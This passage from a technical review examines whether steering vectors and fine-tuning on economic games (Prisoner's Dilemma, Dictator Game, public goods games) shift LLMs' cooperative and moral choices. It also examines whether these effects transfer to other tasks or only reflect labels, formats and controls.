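Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts. The three new vectors were nearly identical to one another, with cosine similarities of 0.98 or more, but their similarity to the saved vector was between −0.011 and −0.016. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value, so the new vectors were no closer to the saved one than random directions would be.

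They also behaved differently. The next table gives the probability of cooperating, which was 0.393 without any intervention.

| Direction | Steering, −5 | Steering, 10 | Clamping, −30 | Clamping, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved vector | 0.005 | 0.821 | 0.000 | 0.925 |
| Average of the fresh vectors | 0.027 | 0.229 | 0.037 | 0.262 |
| Random direction A | 0.739 | 0.006 | 0.786 | 0.111 |
| Random direction B | 0.128 | 0.684 | 0.039 | 0.064 |
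| Random direction C | 0.566 | 0.188 | 0.858 | 0.038 |

Clamping the average of the three fresh vectors in either direction made the model less cooperative than it was without any intervention. One of the three did better on its own, reaching 0.506 at c = 30. Steering with the fresh vectors produced cooperation only at very high strengths. Cooperation reached 0.997 at a strength of 40, but at that strength even the saved vector reduces the text to repetition.

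Lekeas and Stamatopoulos attribute the mismatch to extraction being sensitive to the sample of prompts. But the three fresh vectors came from different samples and still agree closely, so something else about how the saved vector was made must differ. Until someone identifies it, nobody can rebuild the vector used in the transfer test.

Two steering vectors can point in very different directions and still have almost the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that many directions in the residual stream have little effect on the later layers, so adding one of them to a steering vector barely changes the output. They compared two ways of extracting vectors for traits such as politeness and sentiment, and the resulting pairs had similar effects on the text despite cosine similarities between −0.54 and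 0.32. (Two vectors will also seem equivalent if neither does much, which may be why the pair at −0.54 did.) The saved vector is not equivalent to the fresh ones in this sense, because their effects differed. At a strength of 10, the saved vector made the model much more cooperative, while two of the three fresh vectors made it less cooperative and the third raised cooperation only slightly, to 0.464.

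The random directions are a bigger problem. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe them as erratic and inconsistent in sign, which fits direction B but not A or C. Subtracting A or C makes the model more cooperative and adding either makes it less so, under both steering and clamping. A random direction has no correct sign, so we can reverse it. Direction A reversed gives 0.739 at a strength of 5, compared with 0.509 for the saved vector.

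The saved vector still has the widest range under clamping. But if two out of three random directions can also turn cooperation up and down, the ability to change the choice is weak evidence that a direction represents cooperation. These controls come from the Prisoner's Dilemma prompts. The graded effect in the Stag Hunt needs the same comparison, ideally with dozens of random directions.

### Renaming the actions

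Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also had unsteered models play 50 rounds against copies of themselves. When limited to one-word answers, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, while Llama-3-8B nearly always defected. Removing the game's name, rescaling the payoffs or deleting the sentence about the equilibrium did not change this pattern.

When the actions were named "Circle" and "Square" instead of "Cooperate" and "Defect", the three larger models cooperated between 36% and 52% of the time in sampled answers, although the payoffs still made the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. When the models always gave their most likely answer, one cooperated 100% of the time, another 74% and the third 8%. The new names therefore removed the reliable cooperation without making the models uniformly selfish. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the original words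 trigger cooperation.

Other results also suggest that the cooperation was not altruistic. Over 50 rounds, cooperation can be the selfish choice if it keeps the other player cooperating. A larger model's cooperation collapsed when it played Llama-3-8B. With these payoffs, an altruist who cooperates with a cooperator has even more reason to cooperate with a defector, unless it hopes to change the other player's behaviour by retaliating. When asked to reason step by step, Llama-3-70B went from always cooperating to almost always defecting, and the two Qwen models mostly defected as well, though less consistently.

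To test the models without familiar words or payoffs, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 games with random payoffs, each called a "Two-Player Decision Task" with the actions Circle and Square. Six were social dilemmas. Under sampling, the larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time in these six games. The smallest model, which defects in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperated 95% of the time in one of them.

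The 95% cooperation rate doesn't show that Llama-3-8B is altruistic. In this game, the players get 5 and 6 if both defect and 6 and 7 if both cooperate. In another of the six games, they get 3 and 7 if both defect and 4 and 8 if both cooperate. In both games, a player with w ≥ 0.5 will keep cooperating with a cooperator, whichever side it plays. Yet Llama-3-8B's average cooperation rate in the second game was at most 18%, based on the published distance between its play and the equilibrium.

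The labels may explain the difference. In the first game, cooperation means both players choose Circle, while in the second it means one chooses Circle and the other Square. Across the six dilemmas, both Llama models deviated most from the equilibrium in the two where cooperating players choose the same shape. This might be because the Llama models tend to repeat whatever word fills the history, but two games are too few to establish that, and the Qwen models don't show the same pattern.

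The finding that no larger model locks into cooperation also depends on how answers are sampled. In a single run using its most likely answers, Qwen2.5-72B cooperated about 98% of the time in the second of these games. A vector tested on one neutral game with one sampling method could therefore seem to fail or succeed because of the game or the sampling method, not the vector.

### How newer models play

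The models that always cooperated are fairly old. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six more recent models in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. When each game lasted a single round, all six models defected throughout, with or without written reasoning. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found the same in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma for every model except GPT-4o, out of nine tested. Neither result directly contradicts the 50-round games, because a single round removes the selfish reason to cooperate. However, a vector tested on current models would often start from a cooperation rate near zero, where log odds are needed to detect a modest effect.

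Kundu and colleagues also raised cooperation in a way that has little to do with kindness. They told each model how similar its decisions were to the other player's, from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. In their written reasoning, they usually cited their own payoff and rarely the players' total payoff. Suppose a selfish player believes that the other will make the same choice with probability b and will otherwise defect. With Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's payoffs, the expected payoff is 3b for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so this player cooperates if b exceeds 1/3. A vector that changed only this belief could turn a defector into a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it would not change how much a dictator gives in the dictator game, because the recipient makes no choice.

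### Why steering towards altruism might work better

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied the logit lens to Llama-3-8B's residual stream after each layer as it processed a Prisoner's Dilemma prompt. This gives the choice the model would make if it stopped at that layer. Up to layer 23, the model favours defecting. The probability of cooperating then climbs to 0.952 at layer 30, before the last layer brings it back down to 0.393. They call this late rise a cooperative override, and suggest that it explains why Sun and Zhang found it easier to make a model more altruistic than less altruistic. Steering towards cooperation would amplify a mechanism that is already active, while steering away from cooperation would have to overcome it.

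Their own measurements show the opposite asymmetry. A strength of −5 lowers the log odds of cooperating by 4.9 and a strength of 5 raises them by only 0.5, so in this model steering away from cooperation has about ten times the effect of steering towards it. If subtracting the vector at layers 20 to 24 stops the surge before it starts, the same override could explain both asymmetries, but it would not have predicted either.

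The override is also unlikely to explain results in other games. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos say it depends on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", whereas Sun and Zhang found their asymmetry in offers of money, using a different model. A simpler explanation is that Sun and Zhang's unsteered model is similar to a self-interested one.

### Features for sacrifice and for colours

In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) steered models in the Prisoner's Dilemma with individual sparse autoencoder features. In the prompt, the cooperative action is "project green" and the selfish one is "project blue". Each player gets $5 if both cooperate and $3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $7 and the other player gets nothing. The model chooses in the fourth round, and Chojnacki averaged its choices over all 64 possible histories of the first three.

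The main experiment used Gemma-2B, a small Google model. Of the 16,384 features in its autoencoder, 2,339 were active somewhere in the prompt, and Chojnacki tested each of these in both directions. That took nearly 300,000 simulated choices. Similar searches covered a newer Gemma model and Llama-3-8B. Some of the features with large effects were:

| Feature | Model | Defection when added | Defection when subtracted |
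|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | Gemma-2B | 22% | 69% |
| Green | Gemma-2B | 23% | 95% |
| Blue | Gemma-2B | 80% | 4% |
| Environment | Gemma-2-2B | 34% | 84% |
| Environment | Llama-3-8B | 42% | 95% |

Adding the "sacrifice" feature reduced defection, but the features for colours, which have no moral content, had even larger effects. Chojnacki included the colour features as a check, since a feature for "green" should make the model write "green". The sacrifice result therefore proves little, because a feature can raise cooperation just by making a word more likely. The "environment" feature may work this way, since "green" also means environmentally friendly. The "sacrifice" feature has several meanings, and responds to text about hope and victims and to sentences opposing violence.

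With thousands of features, some with morally relevant names would probably have large effects by chance. The "trust" feature, which seems more relevant to this game than most, left defection between 47% and 50%. Swapping the colours would have helped to distinguish the explanations. If blue were the cooperative project, a feature for sacrifice should make the model choose blue, while one that merely favours the word "green" should make it choose green and so defect.

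Chojnacki considers a Llama-3-8B feature for good and bad faith in negotiations the most promising, because it has a single clear meaning and its effect changes fairly steadily with steering strength. Steering with it moved the defection rate between 47% and 75%. The main text says the 47% came from adding the feature, but the appendix says it came from subtracting it. The feature responds to both good and bad faith, so readers can't tell from its name which is right. Chojnacki suggests that steering with it could generalise to real applications, including agents on personal devices and robots, but tested it only in this game, where the model only had to choose between two colours.

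## From games to moral situations that are not games

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a vector extracted from a game can steer a moral choice outside games, such as whether to return a lost wallet. Zhang et al. and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tried their vectors only on other games and on tasks with no moral content. Sun and Zhang tested transfer in the opposite direction, from written dilemmas to games.

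The evidence is therefore indirect. Some researchers have extracted vectors from one kind of moral text and tested them on another. Others have trained models on games, which changes the weights instead of adding a vector, and then looked at how the models behave elsewhere. Both groups have found some transfer, but neither tested vectors extracted from games.

### A vector for past good deeds

In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) asked whether a character's past conduct affects what a model does when it plays that character. In one prompt, the model plays Alex. The prompt mentions something Alex did last week, then describes an unrelated decision. A utility company has credited Alex with €30 by mistake, and Alex can return all, half or none of it. This is close to the lost wallet, although the choice between three amounts also makes it look a little like a Dictator Game.

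The past deeds come from Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday actions that people have rated as morally good or bad. La Cava and Tagarelli grouped 360 of them into 120 blocks, each with one good, one neutral and one bad deed. They paired every block with three of 120 decisions, so that the model faces the same decision after each kind of deed. They also rotated the letters labelling the three options, so that a preference for "A" would cancel out.

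The decisions are about helping, fairness, honesty and responsibility. In the helping decisions, the moral choice is to give the most time or money, while in the fairness decisions it is to take the smallest share. A vector that only made the model prefer larger numbers would be unlikely to work in both.

The vector is the difference between the mean activations for good deeds and for neutral ones; the bad deeds are not used. For each of eight models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, La Cava and Tagarelli used a separate set of prompts to choose the layer and whether to record activations at the end of the past deed or at the end of the whole prompt. They scaled the vector to be, on average, a tenth as long as the activations it was added to, which makes the models easier to compare.

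Without steering, describing a good deed in the prompt instead of a neutral one raised the probability of the moral option in all eight models, by 0.3 to 9.7 percentage points. Bad deeds had less effect. When the prompt attributed the good deed to someone other than the character making the decision, the effect was clearly smaller in four models, but three models still showed an effect. So the effect comes partly from the description of this character and partly from the mention of any good deed.

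In seven of the eight models, adding the vector had a larger effect than describing a good deed. With a neutral deed in the prompt, adding the vector raised the probability of the moral option by up to 17.1 percentage points (in Gemma 2 2B), and subtracting it lowered the probability by up to 16.4 points (in Gemma 2 9B). In one of the published examples, Casey can hold a friend's place in a queue for 30 minutes, 15 minutes or not at all. Gemma 2 2B gave the full 30 minutes a probability of 30.3% without steering, 99.5% with the vector added and 0.9% with it subtracted.

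### A ceiling in Qwen

Qwen 2.5 7B is an example of how a ceiling can hide a vector's effect. Adding the vector multiplied the model's odds of choosing the moral option by 12.1 but raised the probability by only 0.8 percentage points. Subtracting it divided the odds by 11.2 but lowered the probability by only 2.6 points. A model that starts with a probability of about 0.998 would show roughly this pattern and would make the same choice in every case.

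The ceiling probably isn't the whole explanation. Adding the vector at 1.5 times the strength raised Qwen's average probability of choosing the moral option by 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.6 to 6.4. If Qwen had already been almost certain to choose that option in every decision, the changes would all have been tiny and the interval much narrower. The vector seems to have made some choices noticeably more moral and others noticeably less so.

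### Morality or pleasantness

A vector built from good deeds might represent only pleasantness. To test this, La Cava and Tagarelli built a control vector in the same way from accounts of pleasant events with no moral content, and added it at the same layer and length. They compared the two vectors in eight models and two steering directions, for 16 comparisons in total. The moral vector clearly had the greater effect in 15 of them by log odds and in 14 by probability.

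The pleasant vector is a stricter control than a random vector, but the moral vector's margin over it varies a lot between models. In Gemma 2 9B, adding the moral vector raised the log odds by 1.74, compared with only 0.07 for the pleasant vector. In Llama 3.2 3B, the increases were 0.15 and 0.10, so pleasantness could account for most of the moral vector's effect there.

The margin can also overstate the moral vector's effect. When La Cava and Tagarelli subtracted the vectors from Gemma 2 2B, the moral vector's margin over the pleasant one was 23.4 points. But subtracting the moral vector never lowered any model's probability of choosing the moral option by more than 16.4 points. Subtracting the pleasant vector, the control, must therefore have raised Gemma 2 2B's probability by at least 7 points, and this odd side effect widened the margin.

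Random vectors served only to measure damage to the models' general abilities. Scores on standard benchmarks fell by about 1% on average with either random or moral steering vectors.

### Transfer to Moral Stories

La Cava and Tagarelli then applied the same vectors to 200 items from Moral Stories, a dataset of human-written stories compiled by other researchers. Each item states a norm, a situation and a goal, and offers one action that follows the norm and one that breaks it. In one item, the norm is that cheating on a school exam is bad, and Alex needs an A in history to avoid failing the class. Alex can stay up all night to study or hide note cards in a sleeve.

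The table shows how the vectors changed the log odds and the probability (in percentage points) of choosing the action that follows the norm.

| Model | Log odds, vector added | Log odds, vector subtracted | Probability, vector added | Probability, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.70 | −0.15 | +5.6 | +0.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +1.15 | −1.81 | +5.0 | −8.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.46 | −0.44 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
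| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.63 | −2.86 | +0.8 | −6.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.18 | +0.15 | −0.9 | +0.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +1.18 | −0.62 | +1.7 | −2.1 |
| Ministral 8B | +1.03 | −2.38 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +4.48 | −7.96 | −0.5 | −2.1 |

Adding and subtracting the vector both worked as intended in five of the eight models when measured by probability, and in six when measured by log odds. Three of the changes are too small to distinguish from zero: both results of subtracting the vector in Gemma 2 2B, and the −0.5 for Qwen. The five successes include Llama 3.2 3B, where the probabilities moved by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. These changes are statistically significant but would hardly ever alter a choice.

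The smallest model, OLMo 2 1B, moved the wrong way in both directions. It had also responded less than any other model to reading about good deeds, so its vector may contain little about morality.

Log odds can mislead too. The vector barely changed what Qwen would do, although Qwen would seem to be one of the clearest successes if we looked only at log odds. Subtracting the vector lowered the log odds of the moral action by 7.96, which divides the odds by nearly 2,900, yet the probability fell by only 2.1 points. If all the stories were alike, the unsteered model would have had to give the moral action a probability of about 0.99999 to produce both changes. Adding the vector raised the average log odds by 4.48, while the average probability fell slightly. This can happen because a story in which the model becomes even more certain of the moral action can add a lot to the average log odds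 and almost nothing to the average probability.

The size of the vector's effect also differed between the two tasks. Adding the vector raised Llama 3.1 8B's log odds by 0.72 on the original decisions and by 4.63 on Moral Stories. In Gemma 2 2B, the increase was larger on the original decisions (1.94) than on Moral Stories (0.70). So even when a vector transfers, its effect on the source task is a poor predictor of how strong its effect on the target task will be.

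Moral Stories differs from the original decisions more in content than in format. The stories have no amounts to divide and cover a wider range of subjects. But the prompt still includes a named character and a past deed, and the model still has to answer with a letter. The prompt also includes the norm, so the model doesn't have to work out which action is moral. The vector might just make the model more likely to follow any rule in the prompt, and repeating the test without the norms would help rule this out.

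Another of La Cava and Tagarelli's tests avoids the problem, because the original decisions don't come with a norm. They left out one of the four domains when computing the vector and then steered the decisions in that domain. For example, they steered honesty decisions with a vector computed from helping, fairness and responsibility. On average over the four domains, the steering worked in both directions in seven of the eight models. Together with the Moral Stories results, this is fairly good evidence that some models contain a direction that affects moral choices across quite different situations.

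A vector from the Dictator Game might transfer for the same reason, if it contained enough of such a direction. But La Cava and Tagarelli's vector comes from contrasting a good character with an ordinary one, a difference that could matter in almost any decision. A game vector comes from a much narrower contrast, such as between giving $50 and giving nothing.

### Questionnaire answers

Other researchers have built vectors for particular moral concerns and tested them on questionnaires. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, the researchers averaged a model's activations on about 200 short scenarios about it, then subtracted the average on scenarios about the other foundations or about breaches of social convention.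 They did this in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

The steered models answered a standard questionnaire about the five foundations by giving ratings. At the layer that responded best, the rating rose roughly in proportion to the steering strength in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. The vectors also changed answers to a questionnaire on general values and to a question about political ideology. Steering towards loyalty, authority and sanctity made the answers more conservative, consistent with the link psychologists have found in people between these foundations and conservatism.

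These results show transfer from scenarios to ratings, but they don't involve any actions. The vectors also come from a contrast between topics more than between good and bad conduct. A scenario about cruelty and one about bad table manners both describe someone breaking a rule, so they differ largely in that one is about harm. A vector that makes harm more prominent could well raise a model's rating of how much harm matters, but the higher rating wouldn't show whether the same model would return €30.

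Yu and colleagues also found that steering works very differently across model families. They measured how steeply the ratings rose with steering strength, before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. This training raised the slope from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral 7B, but lowered it to between a half and a quarter of its original value in the four Qwen models. A failure to transfer in one assistant model could therefore come from how its developer trained it.

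*Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) reports much less success. Andersen and Dichas gave six models a Norwegian moral foundations questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 1,282 Norwegians. Half the models failed an attention check, often because they gave nearly the same answer to every question. These models' average scores were still quite similar to human scores, because nearly uniform answers tend to fall near the human mean.

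Andersen and Dichas made their own vectors, each from a single pair of Norwegian sentences, and added them at layer 15 in every model. In Gemma 4, a vector for loyalty over betrayal raised the loyalty score by 5.7 points on a scale from 6 to 36, but it also raised authority by 8.4 points and purity by 5.9. Subtracting the vector also raised loyalty slightly. In two Qwen3 models, the same vector brought the scores for all five foundations within 0.13 points of each other. In the one model where Andersen and Dichas tried higher strengths, these flattened the answers further.

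Flattening can look like an improvement. Andersen and Dichas measured how far each model's profile was from the average Norwegian's, adjusting for how much Norwegians differ from one another. Subtracting the loyalty vector reduced this distance from 5.42 to 1.87 in Gemma 4, although it didn't move loyalty in the intended direction. The unsteered model had scored care and fairness far higher than people do, and subtracting the vector lowered both.

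The vectors, the layer, the language and most of the models differed from those Yu and colleagues used, so this is not a failed replication of their results. A vector built from a single pair of sentences also captures any differences between them besides the moral one, and layer 15 may be a poor choice for some models. In the models that passed the attention check, however, persona prompts greatly raised the average scores of the foundations they emphasised, so these models could express different moral profiles in Norwegian even though the vectors didn't produce them.

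### Choices in written dilemmas

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) steered what a model says it would do in moral dilemmas. In one, the model chooses whether to kill a gang's leader, which is the only way to save the gang's hostages. Other versions of the dilemmas spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace strangers with the decision maker's family. These changes usually made the 22 models 5 to 15 points more likely to break the rule.

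They then extracted a vector for each kind of change from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They subtracted the activations on each original dilemma from those on the altered one and averaged the differences, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the change had made the model more willing to break the rule. On 32 held-out dilemmas, adding the vector increased the effect of the altered wording, and subtracting it reduced the effect below zero.

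Sauter and Schirmer describe this as controlling the model's sensitivity to context, but the vector may simply make the model more willing to break rules. Suppose the model breaks the rule 20% of the time in the original dilemma and 30% in the altered one, a sensitivity of 10 points. A vector that adds 15 points to both leaves the sensitivity unchanged. But steering only the altered version gives rates of 20% and 45%, so the sensitivity appears to rise to 25 points. The negative values fit this explanation, because a model that had only stopped responding to context would show an effect of zero. The weighted average makes the explanation more plausible, since it gives more weight to examples in which the model became more willing to break the rule.

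The target here is a choice of action rather than a rating, which is closer to what a game vector would have to change. However, the source and target are dilemmas from the same dataset in the same format, so the result is weak evidence about transfer between different kinds of task.

### Training on the Prisoner's Dilemma

The vectors described so far in this section came from text about morality. Evidence on whether anything learned from a game carries over to other situations has to come from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 2B on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model receives a reward for each move, and training adjusts its weights to make moves with high rewards more likely. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If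 only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0.

Tennant and colleagues wrote the moral values directly into the reward. A "deontological" reward subtracted 3 points when the model defected against a player who had cooperated in the previous round. A "utilitarian" reward was the sum of both players' points. In the prompt, they labelled the two moves "action1" and "action2" and never mentioned cooperation or the game's name. They told the model to get the highest score it could, so the moral rewards often conflicted with the instructions.

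The trained models also played four other two-player games, including the Stag Hunt and the Battle of the Sexes, with the moves renamed "action3" and "action4". In every game, the deontological models almost never defected against a player who had just cooperated. The utilitarian models cooperated nearly all the time, which usually gave the two players a high combined score, but not in a game where that score is highest when both defect.

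The utilitarian models made this mistake because cooperating always raised the players' total in the training game. The total is 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating adds 2 whatever the other player does. A model that always cooperated would earn the maximum utilitarian reward without considering the payoffs, so training would reward this habit as much as a concern for the total.

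The deontological models may also have succeeded by simply copying the other player's last move. A player who does this never defects against someone who has just cooperated. Copying works in every game of this kind, whatever the payoffs, and the deontological models did mostly defect after the other player had defected. The tests would give the same results whether the models had learned to return cooperation for moral reasons or had learned only to copy.

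When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2" after training, the models' behaviour changed, because training had attached a meaning to each label. They also tested three prompts that have no payoffs but still ask the model to choose between the two labels. The models often chose much as they had in the Prisoner's Dilemma, especially if the prompt mentioned a game or another agent's previous action. The effects of training therefore extended beyond games with payoffs, but this may be because the models had learned meanings for the labels. *MoralReason* (2025) argues more broadly that the training and test games are too similar to establish that the moral values generalise.

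Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on example answers instead of using rewards. They calculated the answers from what a player with a given utility function would do. The "rational" player cares only about money. The "moral" player doesn't dislike inequality either, but its utility function includes a separate moral term with a weight of 0.5.

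In the Trust Game, the moral version of GPT-4o invested 99% and was almost as generous when returning money. In the Ultimatum Game, it always proposed an equal split but accepted only 49% of offers, whereas a pure altruist would accept them all. Both versions also sometimes chose actions that didn't fit their own stated beliefs about the other player. These results show that a small set of examples can produce a recognisable pattern of behaviour across several games, but they are not evidence about moral choices outside games.

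### From numerical games to other environments

*Pedagogical Games* (ICML 2026) comes closest to answering the question. The researchers fine-tuned a model only on numerical games between several players, with no moral language. They then tested it in interactive environments whose subject matter was unrelated to the games, where it took up to 35% fewer harmful actions. This is the best evidence so far that moral behaviour learned in a game can carry over to situations that are not games.

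The 35% figure is the largest reduction, so a typical one may be much smaller. A model that acts less often or gives up on difficult tasks will do less harm without being more moral, so the reduction would be more impressive if the model still completed as many tasks as before.

Training helped only when the games suited the model's ability and were repeated public goods games. Pairwise games based on reciprocity did not produce the same transfer. This may be because copying the other player's last move is a good strategy in a pairwise game but does not help in an environment without such a player. A public goods game with several others has no single move to copy, so the model may have to learn something more general, such as giving up a little to benefit a group.

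If this explanation is right, the choice of source game matters for steering too. Chojnacki's features and the vector of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos came from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a model can do well by responding to one opponent. Zhang and colleagues' vector came from the Dictator Game, which has no opponent to copy but no group either. A public goods game might be a better source than either for a vector meant to work outside games.

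### Why a vector might not do what training does

Successful training doesn't show that a steering vector would work. Training changes the weights that multiply the activations, so its effect can differ from one prompt to the next, whereas steering adds the same vector to the activations whatever the prompt contains.

Suppose a model's log odds of cooperating are 1 if the other player has just cooperated and −1 if they have just defected. Training could triple these numbers, to 3 and −3, which would make the model return cooperation much more reliably. A fixed vector that adds 2 to the log odds also raises them to 3 after cooperation, but after defection it raises them from −1 to 1. The table gives the resulting probabilities of cooperating.

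| Other player's last move | Original model | After training | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Defected | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.73 |

The vector makes the model cooperate with everyone, while the trained model cooperates only with those who cooperate. If a researcher tried to capture the effect of training in a vector by averaging the change over partners who cooperate and partners who don't, the result would be (2 − 2) / 2 = 0, and the training would seem to have had no effect.

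In real models, the later layers can respond to the same vector differently depending on the prompt, so adding a fixed vector may still have conditional effects. But the researcher doesn't choose those effects, whereas training can reward the specific ones that are needed. Training can also adjust far more numbers. Tennant and colleagues adjusted roughly 100 million, about 5% as many as the whole model contains, while a steering vector has a few thousand.

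A steering vector would reproduce some trained behaviours more easily than others. The utilitarian models of Tennant and colleagues cooperated almost regardless of the situation, and a vector that pushes every decision the same way could reproduce this. The model in *Pedagogical Games* is harder to assess. If it learned a general reluctance to harm others, such a vector might reproduce much of the improvement. If it learned to recognise which actions would be harmful in each environment, such a vector would probably not be enough.

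## Why a vector can fail when the task format changes

A vector taken from the Dictator Game could fail on the lost wallet even if the model has a moral disposition that matters in both. The vector also contains whatever else separated the two sets of examples it came from, and later layers may process it differently on a new kind of prompt. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that vectors often generalised well, but that for several concepts a reasonable change to the prompt made them fail. Researchers have since measured how much of a vector can reflect the format of its source task, and they can now predict some failures from the activations. Most of this evidence comes from vectors for antonyms, sycophancy, writing style and other things that are easier to test than altruism.

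### What a vector contains besides morality

The unintended contents of a vector can be persona words, as in Zhang and colleagues' prompts, action labels, as in those of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, or tone, since Sun and Zhang's altruistic responses are probably warmer than their self-interested ones. We can write a vector from source task A as

v_A = m + s_A

where m is the moral part that it shares with vectors for the same disposition from other tasks, and s_A is everything specific to task A, such as its labels, number sizes, persona words and tone. Nobody can read m off a single vector, and comparing vectors from two tasks helps only if the tasks are different enough. If both ask for an amount of money, a preference for larger amounts would look like part of m.

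Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, measured how format affects vectors for seven simple concepts, such as antonyms and plurals. They presented each concept through open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

Function vectors and concept vectors are both built from the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between words. A function vector uses the heads that most affect the answer. To find these, researchers scramble the examples in a prompt, paste in one head's average output from intact prompts, and check whether the right answer becomes more likely. A concept vector uses the heads whose outputs are most alike when two prompts share a concept, whatever the format.

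In Llama 3.1 70B, task format affected the direction of function vectors more than the concept did. Vectors from the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though they covered different concepts. Vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple choice. The vectors still grouped by format when the model had to answer with a word, so the letter answers in multiple choice don't fully explain the difference.

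One steering example shows the effect of the format part. The prompt mixes antonym pairs with English-to-French translations and ends with the word "salty". Without steering, the model assigns a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token's probability rose most with each antonym vector, and by how many percentage points.

| Vector | From open-ended English | From open-ended French | From multiple choice |
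|---|---|---|---|
| Function | "sweet", +56 | "su" (probably for "sucré"), +31 | An opening bracket, +53 |
| Concept | "sweet", +49 | "sweet", +54 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from multiple choice makes the model start a multiple-choice answer even though the prompt offers no choices. Similarly, a vector from the Dictator Game could make "50" more likely on a prompt about a wallet.

Across concepts and models, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, while concept vectors were weaker but more consistent across formats. But concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the concept. If moral vectors behave similarly, a format-independent vector might strengthen a moral consideration the prompt already raises but fail to introduce a new one.

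### Which examples give unreliable vectors

Some vectors are unreliable even in the format they were built from. Braun built vectors from 36 multiple-choice datasets about a model's behaviour and personality, using 250 pairs of examples from each. When tested on Llama 2 7B Chat with 500 other questions per dataset, the vectors shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions on average, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

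Vectors worked better when the pairs' activation differences pointed in similar directions. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, which makes the steering vector shorter. A typical difference was about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences have about the same length, their average cosine similarity with the vector is the inverse of this ratio, which is about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the least steerable. So even in the most steerable datasets, the vector's direction accounts for only about a quarter of a typical difference's squared length.

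Agreement between pairs doesn't guarantee that the vector represents the intended trait. Braun also added to each prompt an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Ten pairs then gave almost the same vector as the full set, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in most datasets, but steering worked no better. The pairs probably agreed partly because of the instructions. The same caution applies to Zhang and colleagues' nine prompt pairs, which would agree closely because most contrast the same two words.

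### How the target task responds

Let L_B be the log odds of a particular choice in target task B, and let g_B be the list of how much L_B changes per unit increase in each number in the activations. (In calculus, this is the gradient of L_B.) We can call g_B the task's sensitivity direction. For a small push,

change in L_B ≈ α (v_A · g_B) = α (m · g_B + s_A · g_B)

The moral part and the format part each make their own contribution, and the researcher observes only the sum.

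Suppose the activations contain only two numbers. The first rises when the model considers other people's interests, and the second rises when it is about to write a large number. A vector from the Dictator Game is (1, 2), with a moral part of (1, 0) and a format part of (0, 2). The table shows how this vector changes the log odds of the altruistic answer in four tasks at α = 1. The last column assumes the unsteered model is equally likely to give either answer.

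| Task and altruistic answer | Sensitivity | Effect of moral part | Effect of format part | Total | Probability after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator: a large gift | (1, 1) | +1 | +2 | +3 | 0.95 |
| Lost wallet: returning it | (1, 0) | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0.73 |
| Ultimatum responder: a low minimum | (2, −1) | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Common resource: taking few tokens | (1, −1) | +1 | −2 | −1 | 0.27 |

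The vector makes the altruistic answer more likely in the first two tasks, has no effect in the third and makes it less likely in the fourth. Yet the moral part favours the altruistic answer in all four, so this model does have a disposition that applies everywhere. A strong effect in the source task proves little, because even with no moral part, the vector would still have raised the log odds in the Dictator Game by 2.

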